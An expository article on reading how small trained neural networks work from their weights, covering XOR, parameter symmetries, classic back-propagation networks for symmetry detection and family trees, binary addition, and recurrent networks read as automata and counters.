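# Reading how a small neural network solves its task from its trained weights

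## What it means to read a solution from trained weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that sets those numbers from examples. People choose the procedure and the examples but not the numbers, so they end up with a function that works but no description of how it works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

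Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to describe the procedure a trained network carries out by reverse-engineering the network. Chris Olah coined the term, and according to *Mechanistic?* (2024) it first appeared in public in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between 2020 and 2021. The practice is older than the term. Barez and colleagues count among its forerunners Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work, which showed that units inside a trained network can come to encode recognisable concepts. Nobody has a full description of a large language model, which has billions of weights, but people have studied the weights of some networks with a few dozen or a few thousand and stated the procedure those networks carry out. Such an account is a reading if it is based at least partly on the trained weights.

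### Units, layers and training

A neural network is built from units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the total z through a nonlinear function. The most common choice today is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Older networks mostly used the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, or the similar tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. Used loosely, "the weights" includes the biases too.

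In a feedforward network, units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because two linear layers are always equivalent to one linear layer with different weights, as Jurafsky and Martin (2024) show in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the largest logit.

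Training starts from small random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, and calculus gives the direction in which to change each weight slightly to lower the loss. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction for all the weights at once and repeats this many times. The random start matters because two hidden units with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical. A number called the seed sets the random start, and different seeds generally lead to different final weights, even when the task, examples and network size are the same.

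Recurrent networks also come up often in this literature. A recurrent network handles a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state, between items. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes about the simplest kind. At each step the new state is ReLU(A·h + B·x), where h is the old state, x is the next item, and A and B are tables of weights. After the last item, a third table turns the state into logits. A and B stay the same at every step, so a network with two hidden units that reads two numbers has only ten weights.

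A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in toy tasks, single numbers. An embedding table replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, and most transformers also supply information about the token's position. Attention then moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a score for every position it can read from, turns the scores into proportions, and adds in a blend of the vectors from those positions in those proportions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), an ordinary layer of hidden units, then processes each position separately. After one or more rounds of attention and MLP, an output map converts the final vector into logits. The blending proportions are often called "attention weights", but they change with every input and are not weights in the sense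 used here.

### XOR worked in full

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single unit with a threshold cannot compute it. To do so, the unit's total, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, would have to be positive for (1,0) and (0,1), and adding those two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The total would also have to be zero or negative for (0,0) and (1,1), and adding those gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result.

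Two hidden units are enough. Jurafsky and Martin print a set of weights that works, taken from an earlier textbook (their version puts one more ReLU on the output, which changes nothing for these inputs):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One can read the solution as a procedure: the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts twice any excess over one. This reading also applies to inputs that nobody has tried. The output depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. It is 0 when s is negative, rises with s until s reaches 1, and then falls as 2 − s. The input (3, −2) has a sum of 1, so the output should be 1, and the network does produce that value.

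### Different numbers, same function

Swapping the two hidden units, so that the first has the bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of −2, does not change the output, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Multiplying that unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weight by 1/10 also leaves the network's function unchanged. The unit becomes ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10) with an outgoing weight of −0.2. On the input (1,1) it outputs 10 instead of 1, but it still contributes −2 to y, and y is still 0. Someone who looked at the raw numbers might well think that this unit had strong inputs and hardly affected the answer.

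The first of these changes is called permutation symmetry and the second rescaling symmetry. Permutation works with any nonlinear function, but rescaling by an arbitrary positive factor requires one like ReLU, where multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that such rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh.

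A reader therefore has to standardise the numbers first. In the example, dividing each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by the absolute value of its first incoming weight, and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same amount, is enough to recover 1, 1, −1 and −2. ARC begins its analysis of the ten-weight recurrent network similarly, by rescaling the hidden units until every input weight is either +1 or −1. The signs remain because the scaling factor must be positive.

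A ReLU network's weights can sometimes change in ways other than reordering and rescaling its hidden units while its function stays the same. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) therefore looks for conditions under which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue further ways to change the weights and keep the function. A network can have duplicate units that together do what one unit could, or groups of units whose contributions cancel. One of their examples has no spare units. The tent-shaped function that climbs from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and returns to 0 at x = 1 equals both ReLU(x+1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x−1) and its mirror image, ReLU(1−x) − 2ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x−1). Reordering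 and rescaling cannot turn one network into the other, because at x = 5 the three hidden units of the first output 6, 5 and 4, while those of the second all output 0.

### Weights, activations and behaviour

One can study a trained network's behaviour, its activations or its weights. Its behaviour is the list of inputs and their outputs. Its activations are the values that the units take on particular inputs, such as the h₁ and h₂ columns in the table. Its weights are the fixed numbers that produce both the activations and the behaviour.

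XOR shows that networks with the same behaviour can compute it in different ways. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU units on the task, each from a different random start, with inputs coded as −1 and +1. In 296 of them the loss fell almost to zero, so all 296 give the right answer on all four inputs. After removing differences of order and scale, the researchers found six clusters of solutions among them, of 88, 83, 34, 34, 32 and 25 networks. They do not claim that the six are exhaustive, and another training method might well turn up more. The textbook counting network, once its inputs are recoded, belongs to one of the clusters of 34. In the 83 networks of the second-largest cluster, one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output adds them, which gives the absolute difference between the inputs rather than a count.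 With inputs coded as 0 and 1, the two procedures agree on all four cases but can differ on values in between. For example, on (½, ½) the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

Activations help narrow down what a unit computes, but they depend on the choice of inputs. On the four XOR inputs, h₂ is 1 for (1,1) and 0 otherwise, so someone with only the recorded values would reasonably label it an AND unit. The weights show more generally that h₂ is the amount by which the sum of the inputs exceeds one. Recording activations does not remove the symmetries either, since rescaling a unit by 10 multiplies its recorded values by 10.

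Weights determine how a unit would respond to every possible input, including inputs that never reach it. In a network of several layers, it is hard to know what a late unit responds to without seeing what the earlier layers send it. Most studies examine both weights and activations, and a definition of the field quoted in *Mechanistic?* allows for this with the phrase "often by examining the weights and activations". *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) instead tests whether language models can work from weights alone. It gives the model the weights as text and no means of running the network, and describes the task as "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

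### How good a reading can be

The least that anyone can offer is a plausible story, which may be false. For the textbook network, one such story is that h₁ computes OR, h₂ computes AND, and XOR is "OR but not AND". The logic is correct and many people would accept it on sight, but it doesn't describe this network, because the table shows that h₁ is 2 on the input (1,1), where OR would be 1. The usual terms for this distinction come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds the requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites a 2018 finding that an explanation method cannot be explaining a model if it gives the same output after someone replaces the model's weights with random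 ones.

A reading is more credible if it correctly predicts the effect of an ablation, which means removing or altering part of the network and running it again. Setting h₂ to 0 in the XOR network changes the outputs for the four inputs, in the order of the table, to 0, 1, 1, 2. This is what we would expect if h₁ is a count. If h₁ were OR, the outputs would be 0, 1, 1, 1. The prediction must specify the replacement value, because holding h₂ at its average over the four inputs, 0.25, gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 instead.

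*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) sets out criteria that Jacovi and Goldberg developed from this kind of test. Removing the parts that an explanation marks as important should damage performance, and removing the rest should not. The explanation should also be the same for any two models that compute the same function. This last criterion rightly rules out ranking units by the raw size of their weights. Taken literally, though, it seems too strong for reading weights, because the two tent networks compute the same function by different steps, and a faithful account should differ between them. Removal tests also have a practical problem in larger networks, where the parts interact, so the effect of removing one may depend on what the others are doing.

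The third standard is to build a network that does the same job, with weights set by hand from the reading alone, since someone who understands the procedure should be able to build it. The OR story fails this standard too, because no single ReLU unit can output 0, 1, 1, 1 on the four inputs. But a hand-built network can do the same job without working the same way. A hand-built copy of the textbook XOR network would match the outputs of all 296 networks that Theiss and colleagues kept, but would describe the inner workings of only 34. ARC had the same problem with a 432-weight recurrent network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. Its researchers used a partial reading to build a network that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. Their network needed 22 hidden units where the trained one has 16, and they could not match most of the trained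 units to units in their own version. They do not count the trained network as explained.

The most demanding standard requires a reading to yield a figure for how often the network is right, either a proven lower bound on its accuracy or an estimate worked out from the weights without running the network on sampled inputs. A proof should be compact, meaning much shorter than checking every input, because an exhaustive check can be done without understanding the network. For example, someone could prove that the XOR network is always right by running it on its four inputs, with no idea of how it works. An estimate deduced from the network's structure, which ARC calls a mechanistic estimate, should come at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

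## Feedforward networks read by eye: symmetry, family trees and binary addition

People began reading trained weights almost as soon as back-propagation gave them a practical way to train hidden units. Back-propagation works backwards from the output to calculate how changing each weight would change the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) brought the method to a wide audience in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. To show that hidden units could learn something useful, they printed the weights of a small trained network and explained what each weight was for.

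### A network that detects mirror symmetry

The network has six inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output should be on when the string of inputs reads the same in both directions. The string 100001 is symmetric in this sense and 100100 is not. The first three digits of a symmetric string fix the other three, so only 8 of the 64 possible strings qualify. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units. All three units use the sigmoid, so a unit is close to 1 ("on") when its total is well above zero and close to 0 ("off") when its total is well below. Rumelhart and colleagues started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3, and training took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 strings, or 91,200 presentations. It produced these weights from the inputs to the hidden units:

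| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

In each row, two weights at the same distance from the middle are equal in size and opposite in sign. Leaving aside the bias, the total of the first hidden unit is therefore

14.2(x₁ − x₆) − 3.6(x₂ − x₅) + 7.2(x₃ − x₄).

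For a symmetric string every bracket is 0, so the total is 0, and the same holds for the second hidden unit. Both hidden units have a negative bias, so both are off. The output unit then receives only its own positive bias, so it is on.

Any other string makes at least one bracket 1 or −1, and the network works only if the weighted brackets never cancel. If the three weights were all the same size, say 5, 110000 would give 5 − 5 = 0 and the network would wrongly treat it as symmetric. Sizes in the ratio 1:2:3 would fail too, because 3 = 1 + 2. The trained sizes, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, are very nearly in the ratio 1:2:4. The two inner brackets can never cancel the outer one because 14.2 is more than 3.6 + 7.2, and they cannot cancel each other because 7.2 is more than 3.6. Among asymmetric strings, 110100 comes closest to zero, at 3.4 (its reverse gives −3.4).

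Rumelhart and colleagues explain that each of the eight patterns that can occur in one half of the string sends a hidden unit a different sum, so only the mirror image in the other half can balance it exactly. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 work like binary place values. Other ratios, such as 2:3:4, would also work, but only 1:2:4 spaces the eight sums evenly.

The first hidden unit misses half of the asymmetric strings, such as 000001, because its total is negative for them and it stays off, as it does for a symmetric string. The second unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it comes on for those strings. Each hidden unit has a weight of −8.8 to the output, whose bias is 6.4, so one active hidden unit brings the output's total down to −2.4 and turns the output off. Together the two units respond to the size of the imbalance whatever its direction, much like the XOR networks that compute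 an absolute difference.

A single hidden unit would not be enough, whatever its weights, for the same reason that a single unit cannot compute XOR. The strings 000000 and 100001 would have to lie on one side of a threshold and 100000 and 000001 on the other, which is impossible because the weighted inputs of each pair add up to the same total.

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the longer technical report by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), describes a different network for the same task, which took 1,208 sweeps to train. Its largest weights, about 12, are on the innermost pair of inputs and its smallest, about 3, are on the outermost, but this order makes no difference to the argument. The researchers had not expected two hidden units to be enough for strings of every length they tried, and they wrote that training had found "a much more elegant solution" than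 they had considered. In their explanation, they mistakenly write that an active hidden unit turns the output on. It must turn the output off, because the output is already on for symmetric strings.

This is a strong reading by the standards set out earlier. It accounts for all 64 answers and gives enough detail to build a working network by hand. Training used all 64 strings, so no unseen inputs of that length were left to test its predictions, but the reading implies that the design extends to longer strings if the weights keep doubling.

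### Hinton's family trees

The 1986 *Nature* paper also includes a larger network, which *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) covers in more detail. Its task is based on two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. With twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, the trees yield 104 facts. Given a person and a relationship, the network should turn on the output for every right answer, so for Colin and "aunt" it should turn on the outputs for both of his aunts.

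Each of the 24 people and each relationship has its own input unit, so the inputs don't indicate who is English or who is old. The person inputs feed one group of six hidden units, and the relationship inputs feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 outputs, one for each person. Six units are too few for each person to have their own, so the network has to use the same units for different people.

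The weights from the person inputs are easy to read because only one of those inputs is on at a time. Each hidden unit in the person group therefore receives that person's weight plus the bias, so its 24 weights show how it responds to each person. Hinton drew the weights as black and white rectangles, with each Italian directly below their English counterpart. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so English and Italian counterparts had very similar patterns of activity, and what the network learned about one tree could help with the other.

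None of the six units for the first person encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explains that every relationship in the task already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex is redundant. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. He expected that a relationship such as "spouse" would have made the first person's sex useful to encode, but he does not report testing this.

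Hinton also adjusted the training to make the weights easier to interpret. After every update he reduced each weight by 0.2%, a technique called weight decay, so that a weight stayed large only if it helped to reduce the error. He trained this way for 1,500 sweeps, although 573 sweeps without weight decay were enough to make the error negligible.

This reading is much less complete than that of the symmetry network. Hinton displays 216 of the network's 576 connections, all of which come directly from the inputs. He names what three of the six person units respond to, but he does not explain how the central layer combines a person with a relationship to reach an answer. As an illustration, he suggests that a central unit could activate "old" in the answer if the first person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, but he does not derive this from the trained weights.

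To test whether the network had learned the structure of the families, Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* mentions only a network that got all four. Four cases are very few, since a network that is right 70% of the time on such facts would get all four about a quarter of the time.

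In *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012) argue that the four test cases were also unsuitable, and that Hinton had no control condition to show that the network was using one tree to answer questions about the other. Their experiment dealt with both problems and still supported his conclusion. According to the notes on Hinton's dataset *Kinship* (1986), Ross Quinlan repeated the test 20 times with FOIL, a program that learns logical rules, and got 78 of the 80 cases right. So a program can do well on this test without hidden units that encode people in the way Hinton described.

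cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026), a catalogue for which AI agents re-implemented 53 tasks from Hinton's papers, includes more runs of the family-tree network. In its *Family trees / kinship task*, six of ten random starts learned all the training facts, and the ten runs averaged 1.9 correct answers on four held-out facts. In the run displayed on the page, nationality, generation and branch are visible in the weights, but each is spread over several units, and two of the units that separate English from Italian also separate the branches. The re-implementation used a different nonlinear function, a different loss and no weight decay, so it is not a direct check on Hinton's results. The missing weight decay may be one reason the units are less tidy. Another replication, jerryy33's *Learning by back-propagating*, describes the symmetry network as easy to reverse-engineer completely, but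 finds some of the family-tree weights uninterpretable.

### Adding binary numbers without carrying

People add binary numbers column by column and carry a 1 when a column overflows. The 1985 report includes a network design that does this for two-bit numbers, with two hidden units for the carries, and training sometimes found essentially that design. About half the time it got stuck on a network that gave one wrong answer, 3 + 3 = 4. A third hidden unit fixed this but made the network harder to read. Rumelhart and colleagues could describe two of the three hidden units in a sentence each, but gave a table of responses for the other. They conceded that it was hard to see why the connections always led to the right answer.

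In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Casey Primozic (2023) also expected to find carries, in networks that add 8-bit numbers. The networks have sixteen inputs for the digits of the two numbers, coded as −1 and +1, and eight outputs for the digits of the sum. Anything beyond the eighth digit is dropped, so 255 + 1 gives 0. Primozic started with five layers and several thousand parameters and kept shrinking the network. Perfect solutions became rarer and depended more on lucky initial weights, but they still occurred in a network with layers of 12, 10 and 8 units and 422 parameters.

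The second and third layers use tanh. The first uses Ameo, a function Primozic had designed for logic tasks. Its graph looks like one cycle of a flattened sine wave. Because the curve rises and falls, a single Ameo unit can compute XOR.

At first Primozic saw no pattern in the weights, except that many were close to round numbers such as 0.5 and −0.25. So during training Primozic repeatedly set those weights to the round numbers and let training adjust the rest. After several rounds a pattern appeared in the first layer. One unit's weights on the eight digits of the first number, for instance, have sizes of about 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 0. The non-zero ones roughly double from each digit to the next, as place values do, and the weights on the second number have nearly the same sizes. A unit with such weights adds the two numbers and converts the result from separate digits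 into a single quantity before applying the nonlinear function. Primozic compares it with a digital-to-analogue converter, the kind of circuit that turns stored digits into a signal for a loudspeaker.

The network then has to turn this quantity back into digits, which it can do without carrying. As a number counts up from 0, its last binary digit repeats the cycle 0, 1, the next digit repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, and the cycle doubles in length with each further digit. A digit is 1 when the number falls in the second half of that digit's cycle. For example, 5 + 6 = 11, and 11 falls in the second half of the cycles of length 2, 4 and 16 but the first half of the cycle of length 8. The digits from right to left are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 1, which is 11 written in binary as 1011.

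A wave of the right length therefore gives a digit directly from the sum. When Primozic plotted the outputs of some first-layer units against the sum, they were waves, with periods of 4, 8 and 32 among others. The later layers mostly select and combine these waves, and their tanh functions flatten the peaks and troughs towards +1 and −1. Training with an ordinary sine in place of Ameo gave much the same solution, with weights that were fractions of π. (Language models also represent numbers in a periodic way, on circles, according to Goodfire, an interpretability company.)

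Some of the adder remained unexplained. In the sine version, the network built one of the signals it needed by adding three waves, −sin(x/2) + sin(x/4) − sin(x/6). The result is close to sin(x/2 + π), and Primozic did not know whether this was a coincidence. The match is close partly because shifting a sine by π only reverses its sign, which makes the target −sin(x/2), the first of the three waves. The other two nearly cancel over one full cycle of that wave, from −2π to 2π, where their sum stays within about 0.22 of zero. It is still unclear why the network includes them.

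The printed weights also differ from the description in that six of the twelve first-layer units subtract a digit they should add, because their largest weights for the two numbers have opposite signs. This is probably harmless, since adding 1 and subtracting 1 have the same effect on whether a total is odd or even. But swapping the two numbers might change the network's output, and Primozic's accuracy check seems not to have covered every order. It used 32,385 combinations, which Primozic describes as all of them, but two 8-bit numbers can form 65,536 ordered pairs. Primozic also reports no ablations, so the account of the later layers is based on inspection alone.

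### How typical these networks are

In all three cases the reader had few units to examine and knew what every input stood for. The tasks also have a structure that a person can recognise in a row of numbers, whether mirror pairs, generations of a family or place values. It helped that most of the explained weights were attached directly to the inputs. Units in later layers take their inputs from other hidden units, whose meanings are not given in advance. Hinton's account stops at these later layers, and Primozic's becomes brief there.

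We can't learn from these reports how often a trained network is readable, because their authors chose which networks to show. Rumelhart and colleagues call the results in their 1985 report a sample. After presenting several networks with simple interpretations, they add that hidden units are much more often "not readily interpreted", especially when there are more of them than the task requires. Primozic selected a run that reached a perfect solution and then altered its weights before reading them. A correct reading of one network may also not apply to another trained on the same task.

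The 1985 report has a good example of this, a task in which the network must tell a T from a C. Each letter consists of five squares and can appear in any of four orientations. Each hidden unit receives input from a different 3×3 patch of the image, and all of them share the same nine weights. Different runs produced at least four kinds of solution. One has a positive weight in the centre and negative weights around it, which detects the protruding end of the T. Another responds to vertical bars. A third responds to diagonal bars, and a T turns on five hidden units while a C turns on only three. In the most common solution, all nine weights are negative, so a hidden unit is on unless the letter touches its patch. The network then distinguishes the letters by a difference of one unit, because a C is slightly more compact than a T and turns off 20 units instead of 21.

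The symmetry solution is more stable. cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection* repeats the 1986 experiment from 30 random starts. Twenty networks learned the task, and 17 of those had weights in the ratio 1:2:4, though the largest weight could be on any of the three pairs. The other three had different ratios, which the argument about cancellation allows. Of the ten that failed, four answered "not symmetric" to every string, which is right 87.5% of the time, and six did only slightly better. So the 1986 reading, apart from the order of the weights, describes most of the networks that succeeded. The exact proportions may not apply to the original set-up, since these runs coded the inputs as −1 and +1 and used a higher learning rate. With inputs of 0 and 1, cybertronai found the same structure less reliably.

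Rumelhart and colleagues had reported that training very rarely gets stuck in a poor solution. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack tested how far that depends on the starting weights by training networks with two hidden units on XOR and varying the range from which they drew those weights. Failures were rare when the weights started between −0.5 and 0.5. When they widened the range to limits between ±2 and ±4, 5% to 50% of the networks had still not learned XOR after 50,000 passes through the four examples. The 1986 networks had started within ±0.3, a range Kolen and Pollack called the "eye of the storm".

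Kolen and Pollack also looked at which solution each set of starting weights led to, using the simpler function OR. They varied two of the starting weights in very small steps and grouped the resulting networks by the signs of their nine weights and biases. They found 37 groups, and in some regions arbitrarily close starting weights could lead to different groups. This count overstates the number of different procedures, because reordering the hidden units can move a network to another group, and some of the networks had not finished learning. Kolen and Pollack acknowledged that the grouping was approximate, but concluded that anyone who bases a theoretical claim on a trained network should specify its initial conditions exactly or file them in a public database.

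## Recurrent networks read as state machines and counters

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so understanding what a weight does requires working out the effect of applying it repeatedly. Suppose a single linear unit multiplies its state by a weight w at each step. With w = 1, the state never changes. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the starting value is left with w = 0.9, while with w = 1.1 the value has grown 117-fold. If w is negative, the state's sign alternates. In a feedforward network, the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 would hardly matter.

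In a network with several units, such as ARC's network for finding the second-largest number, the effect of each weight also depends on the states of the other units. Most readings of recurrent networks therefore describe how the network's state changes. Some group the possible states into a finite set, as in a state machine, and others treat the state as a point moving through a continuous space.

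### Extracting a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. An automaton with four states can reject every string of 0s and 1s that contains three 0s in a row. Three of the states record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one or two. A third 0 in a row sends the machine to the fourth state, where it stays.

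Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), trained networks to accept or reject strings according to rules of this sort, then extracted an automaton from each network. In their networks, each weight multiplies the product of a state unit and an input unit, so the new value of unit i is the sigmoid of Σ WᵢⱼₖSⱼIₖ, where S is the state and I is the input. Only one input unit is on at a time, so the network has a separate table of state-to-state weights for each symbol, much as an automaton has a separate list of transitions for each one.

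The extraction divides each unit's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal parts, which gives q^N regions for N units. It starts from the network's initial state, feeds in each symbol and records the region where the new state lands. Each new region becomes a state of the automaton, and landing in a region already recorded adds a transition to its existing state. When no new regions appear, a standard algorithm merges any states that no future input could tell apart.

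To test the method on a grammar they did not know, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton, then trained four networks on labels from the automaton for the first 1,000 strings. Three networks learned the labels. Different values of q produced different extracted automata, most with more than 100 states. But the researchers extracted the same ten-state automaton from a network with ten units at q = 2 and from one with six units at q = 2, 3 and 4. They preferred small automata that appeared often, so they guessed that this was the original, and they were correct.

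They then tried all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. The networks usually misclassified less than 1% of them, and the extracted automaton misclassified none. The automaton is therefore a good description of the grammar but a slightly inaccurate one of the network, because the two disagree wherever the network makes a mistake. The rule for choosing among automata also favours the grammar behind the training strings over the closest match to any one network. The method runs the network without examining individual weights, so it gives the states and transitions but doesn't show how the weights produce them.

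Extraction has since become more reliable. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, obtained faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages. Other systems extract states and then turn them into a program.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) argues that extraction can produce a state machine that the network does not implement. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Two nearby points in a network's state space may not meet this condition. One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, with output A in the lowest third of the range, B in the middle third and C in the top third. Starting from 0.100 and 0.101, the outputs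 agree through seven doublings. After the eighth, the numbers are 0.6 and 0.856, so the first gives B and the second gives C. Dividing the state space into smaller regions only delays this kind of disagreement.

Kolen showed the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three state units. A thousand starting states, all within 0.01 of a common centre, gave the same output at first. By the seventh step they lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of states the network can reach. An extraction method would find a state with several possible successors and produce a machine that behaves partly at random, although the network is deterministic.

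Kolen's second example concerns the choice of regions. An observer records at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right (r) or the left (l). The record is a run of r's followed by a run of l's of the same length, give or take one. Checking that the runs match for wheels of all speeds requires a memory that can count without limit, which no finite automaton has. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, three runs have to match, which puts the language in a still more demanding class. The wheel is the same in both cases, and Kolen concluded that "the researcher's bias" makes a system equivalent to a finite automaton. The example is weaker when applied to a single network, because a wheel with a fixed speed produces only a few different combinations of runs, and the need for unlimited memory comes from pooling many wheels.

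One response was to build networks with discrete states from the start. Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth function in the state units with a step function, and Das and Mozer made the network cluster its states during training. Kolen replied that the clusters in Zeng and colleagues' network exist by construction, as in a digital circuit, and that efficient algorithms for learning such automata already existed. He did not object to the approach for people who only want the automaton and discard the network.

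Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996) gave a better, theoretical answer. It showed that a network that behaves like a finite automaton despite small disturbances must keep the automaton's states in separate regions, so the partition exists however the network is analysed. Kolen's objection still applies to networks whose behaviour depends on exact values, and a short test may not reveal which kind a network is. An extracted automaton should therefore be tested on long strings, which give small differences time to grow.

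### A network that counts

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. No finite automaton can recognise this language, because it would need a different state for every n. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next symbol in such strings and found that the movement of its state acted as a counter. An earlier technical report by Rodriguez, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), describes networks of this kind with only two hidden units. The strings follow one another without a break. The network cannot predict when the first b will come, but from then on it should predict the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string.

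While the network reads a's, its input is constant and can be added to the biases. The new value of the first hidden unit is then σ(w₁₁x + w₁₂y + b₁), where σ is the sigmoid and x and y are the old values of the two units. The second unit has a similar formula. Reading b's changes only the biases and not the four recurrent weights, so the network applies one map for a and another for b. Each map has a fixed point, a state that it leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the state's displacement from it by a roughly constant factor along each of two directions. A factor with absolute value below 1 brings the state closer, one with absolute value above 1 moves it away, and a negative factor makes it switch sides at each step.

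The rates can be calculated from the weights. Where the sigmoid's output is x, its slope is x(1 − x), so a single unit with a weight w to itself has a rate of w·x(1 − x) at a fixed point x. If w is −5 and the bias for a puts the fixed point at 0.2, the rate for a is −5 × 0.16 = −0.8. If the bias for b puts it at 0.5, the rate for b is −5 × 0.25 = −1.25. The same weight therefore produces contraction for a and expansion for b, and the two rates are exact inverses, since −0.8 × −1.25 = 1. With two hidden units, the rates are the eigenvalues of a 2×2 matrix of slopes times weights.

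To see how this counts, let the distance from the fixed point start at 1 and ignore the jump from one fixed point to the other. On aaabbb the distance goes

1 → −0.8 → 0.64 → −0.512 → 0.64 → −0.8 → 1.

Each a shrinks the distance and each b expands it again. The output weights only have to place a boundary between 0.64 and 1 for the network to predict an a exactly when the last b has arrived. The alternating sign makes this easier, because with positive rates the boundary would have to fit in the narrower gap between 0.8 and 1. This may be one reason for a finding that Wiles, Blair and Bodén report in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, that networks with positive rates usually generalise less well.

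In the trained network that Wiles and colleagues analyse, the rates are −0.775 for a and −1.36 for b, whose product is 1.05. The jump matters too, because the first b has to put the state at the right distance from the second fixed point. According to the 1995 report, this works if the fixed point for a lies on the line along which the map for b pulls states towards its own fixed point. The report compares four networks:

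| Rate for a | Rate for b | Product | Longest n handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 7 |
| 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | 8 |
| −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 | 16 |
| −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 | 25 |

Four networks is a small sample, but the two with nearly inverse rates did far better than the other two. The network that reached n = 16 had trained only on strings up to n = 11.

Small errors limit how high the network can count. With rates of −0.8 and −1.25, the distance is about 0.0115 after 20 a's and 0.0092 after 21, a difference of only about 0.002. The b's then magnify any error made at the turning point. An error of 0.001 grows to about 0.09 over 20 b's, which is harmless, but to 0.8 over 30 b's, which is more than the gap between 0.64 and 1. A mismatch between the rates also compounds. If their product is 1.03 instead of 1, the factor reaches about 1.7 over 16 a's and 16 b's. Maass and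 Orponen proved in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that any amount of noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata, so no amount of training can make a noisy network of this kind count without limit.

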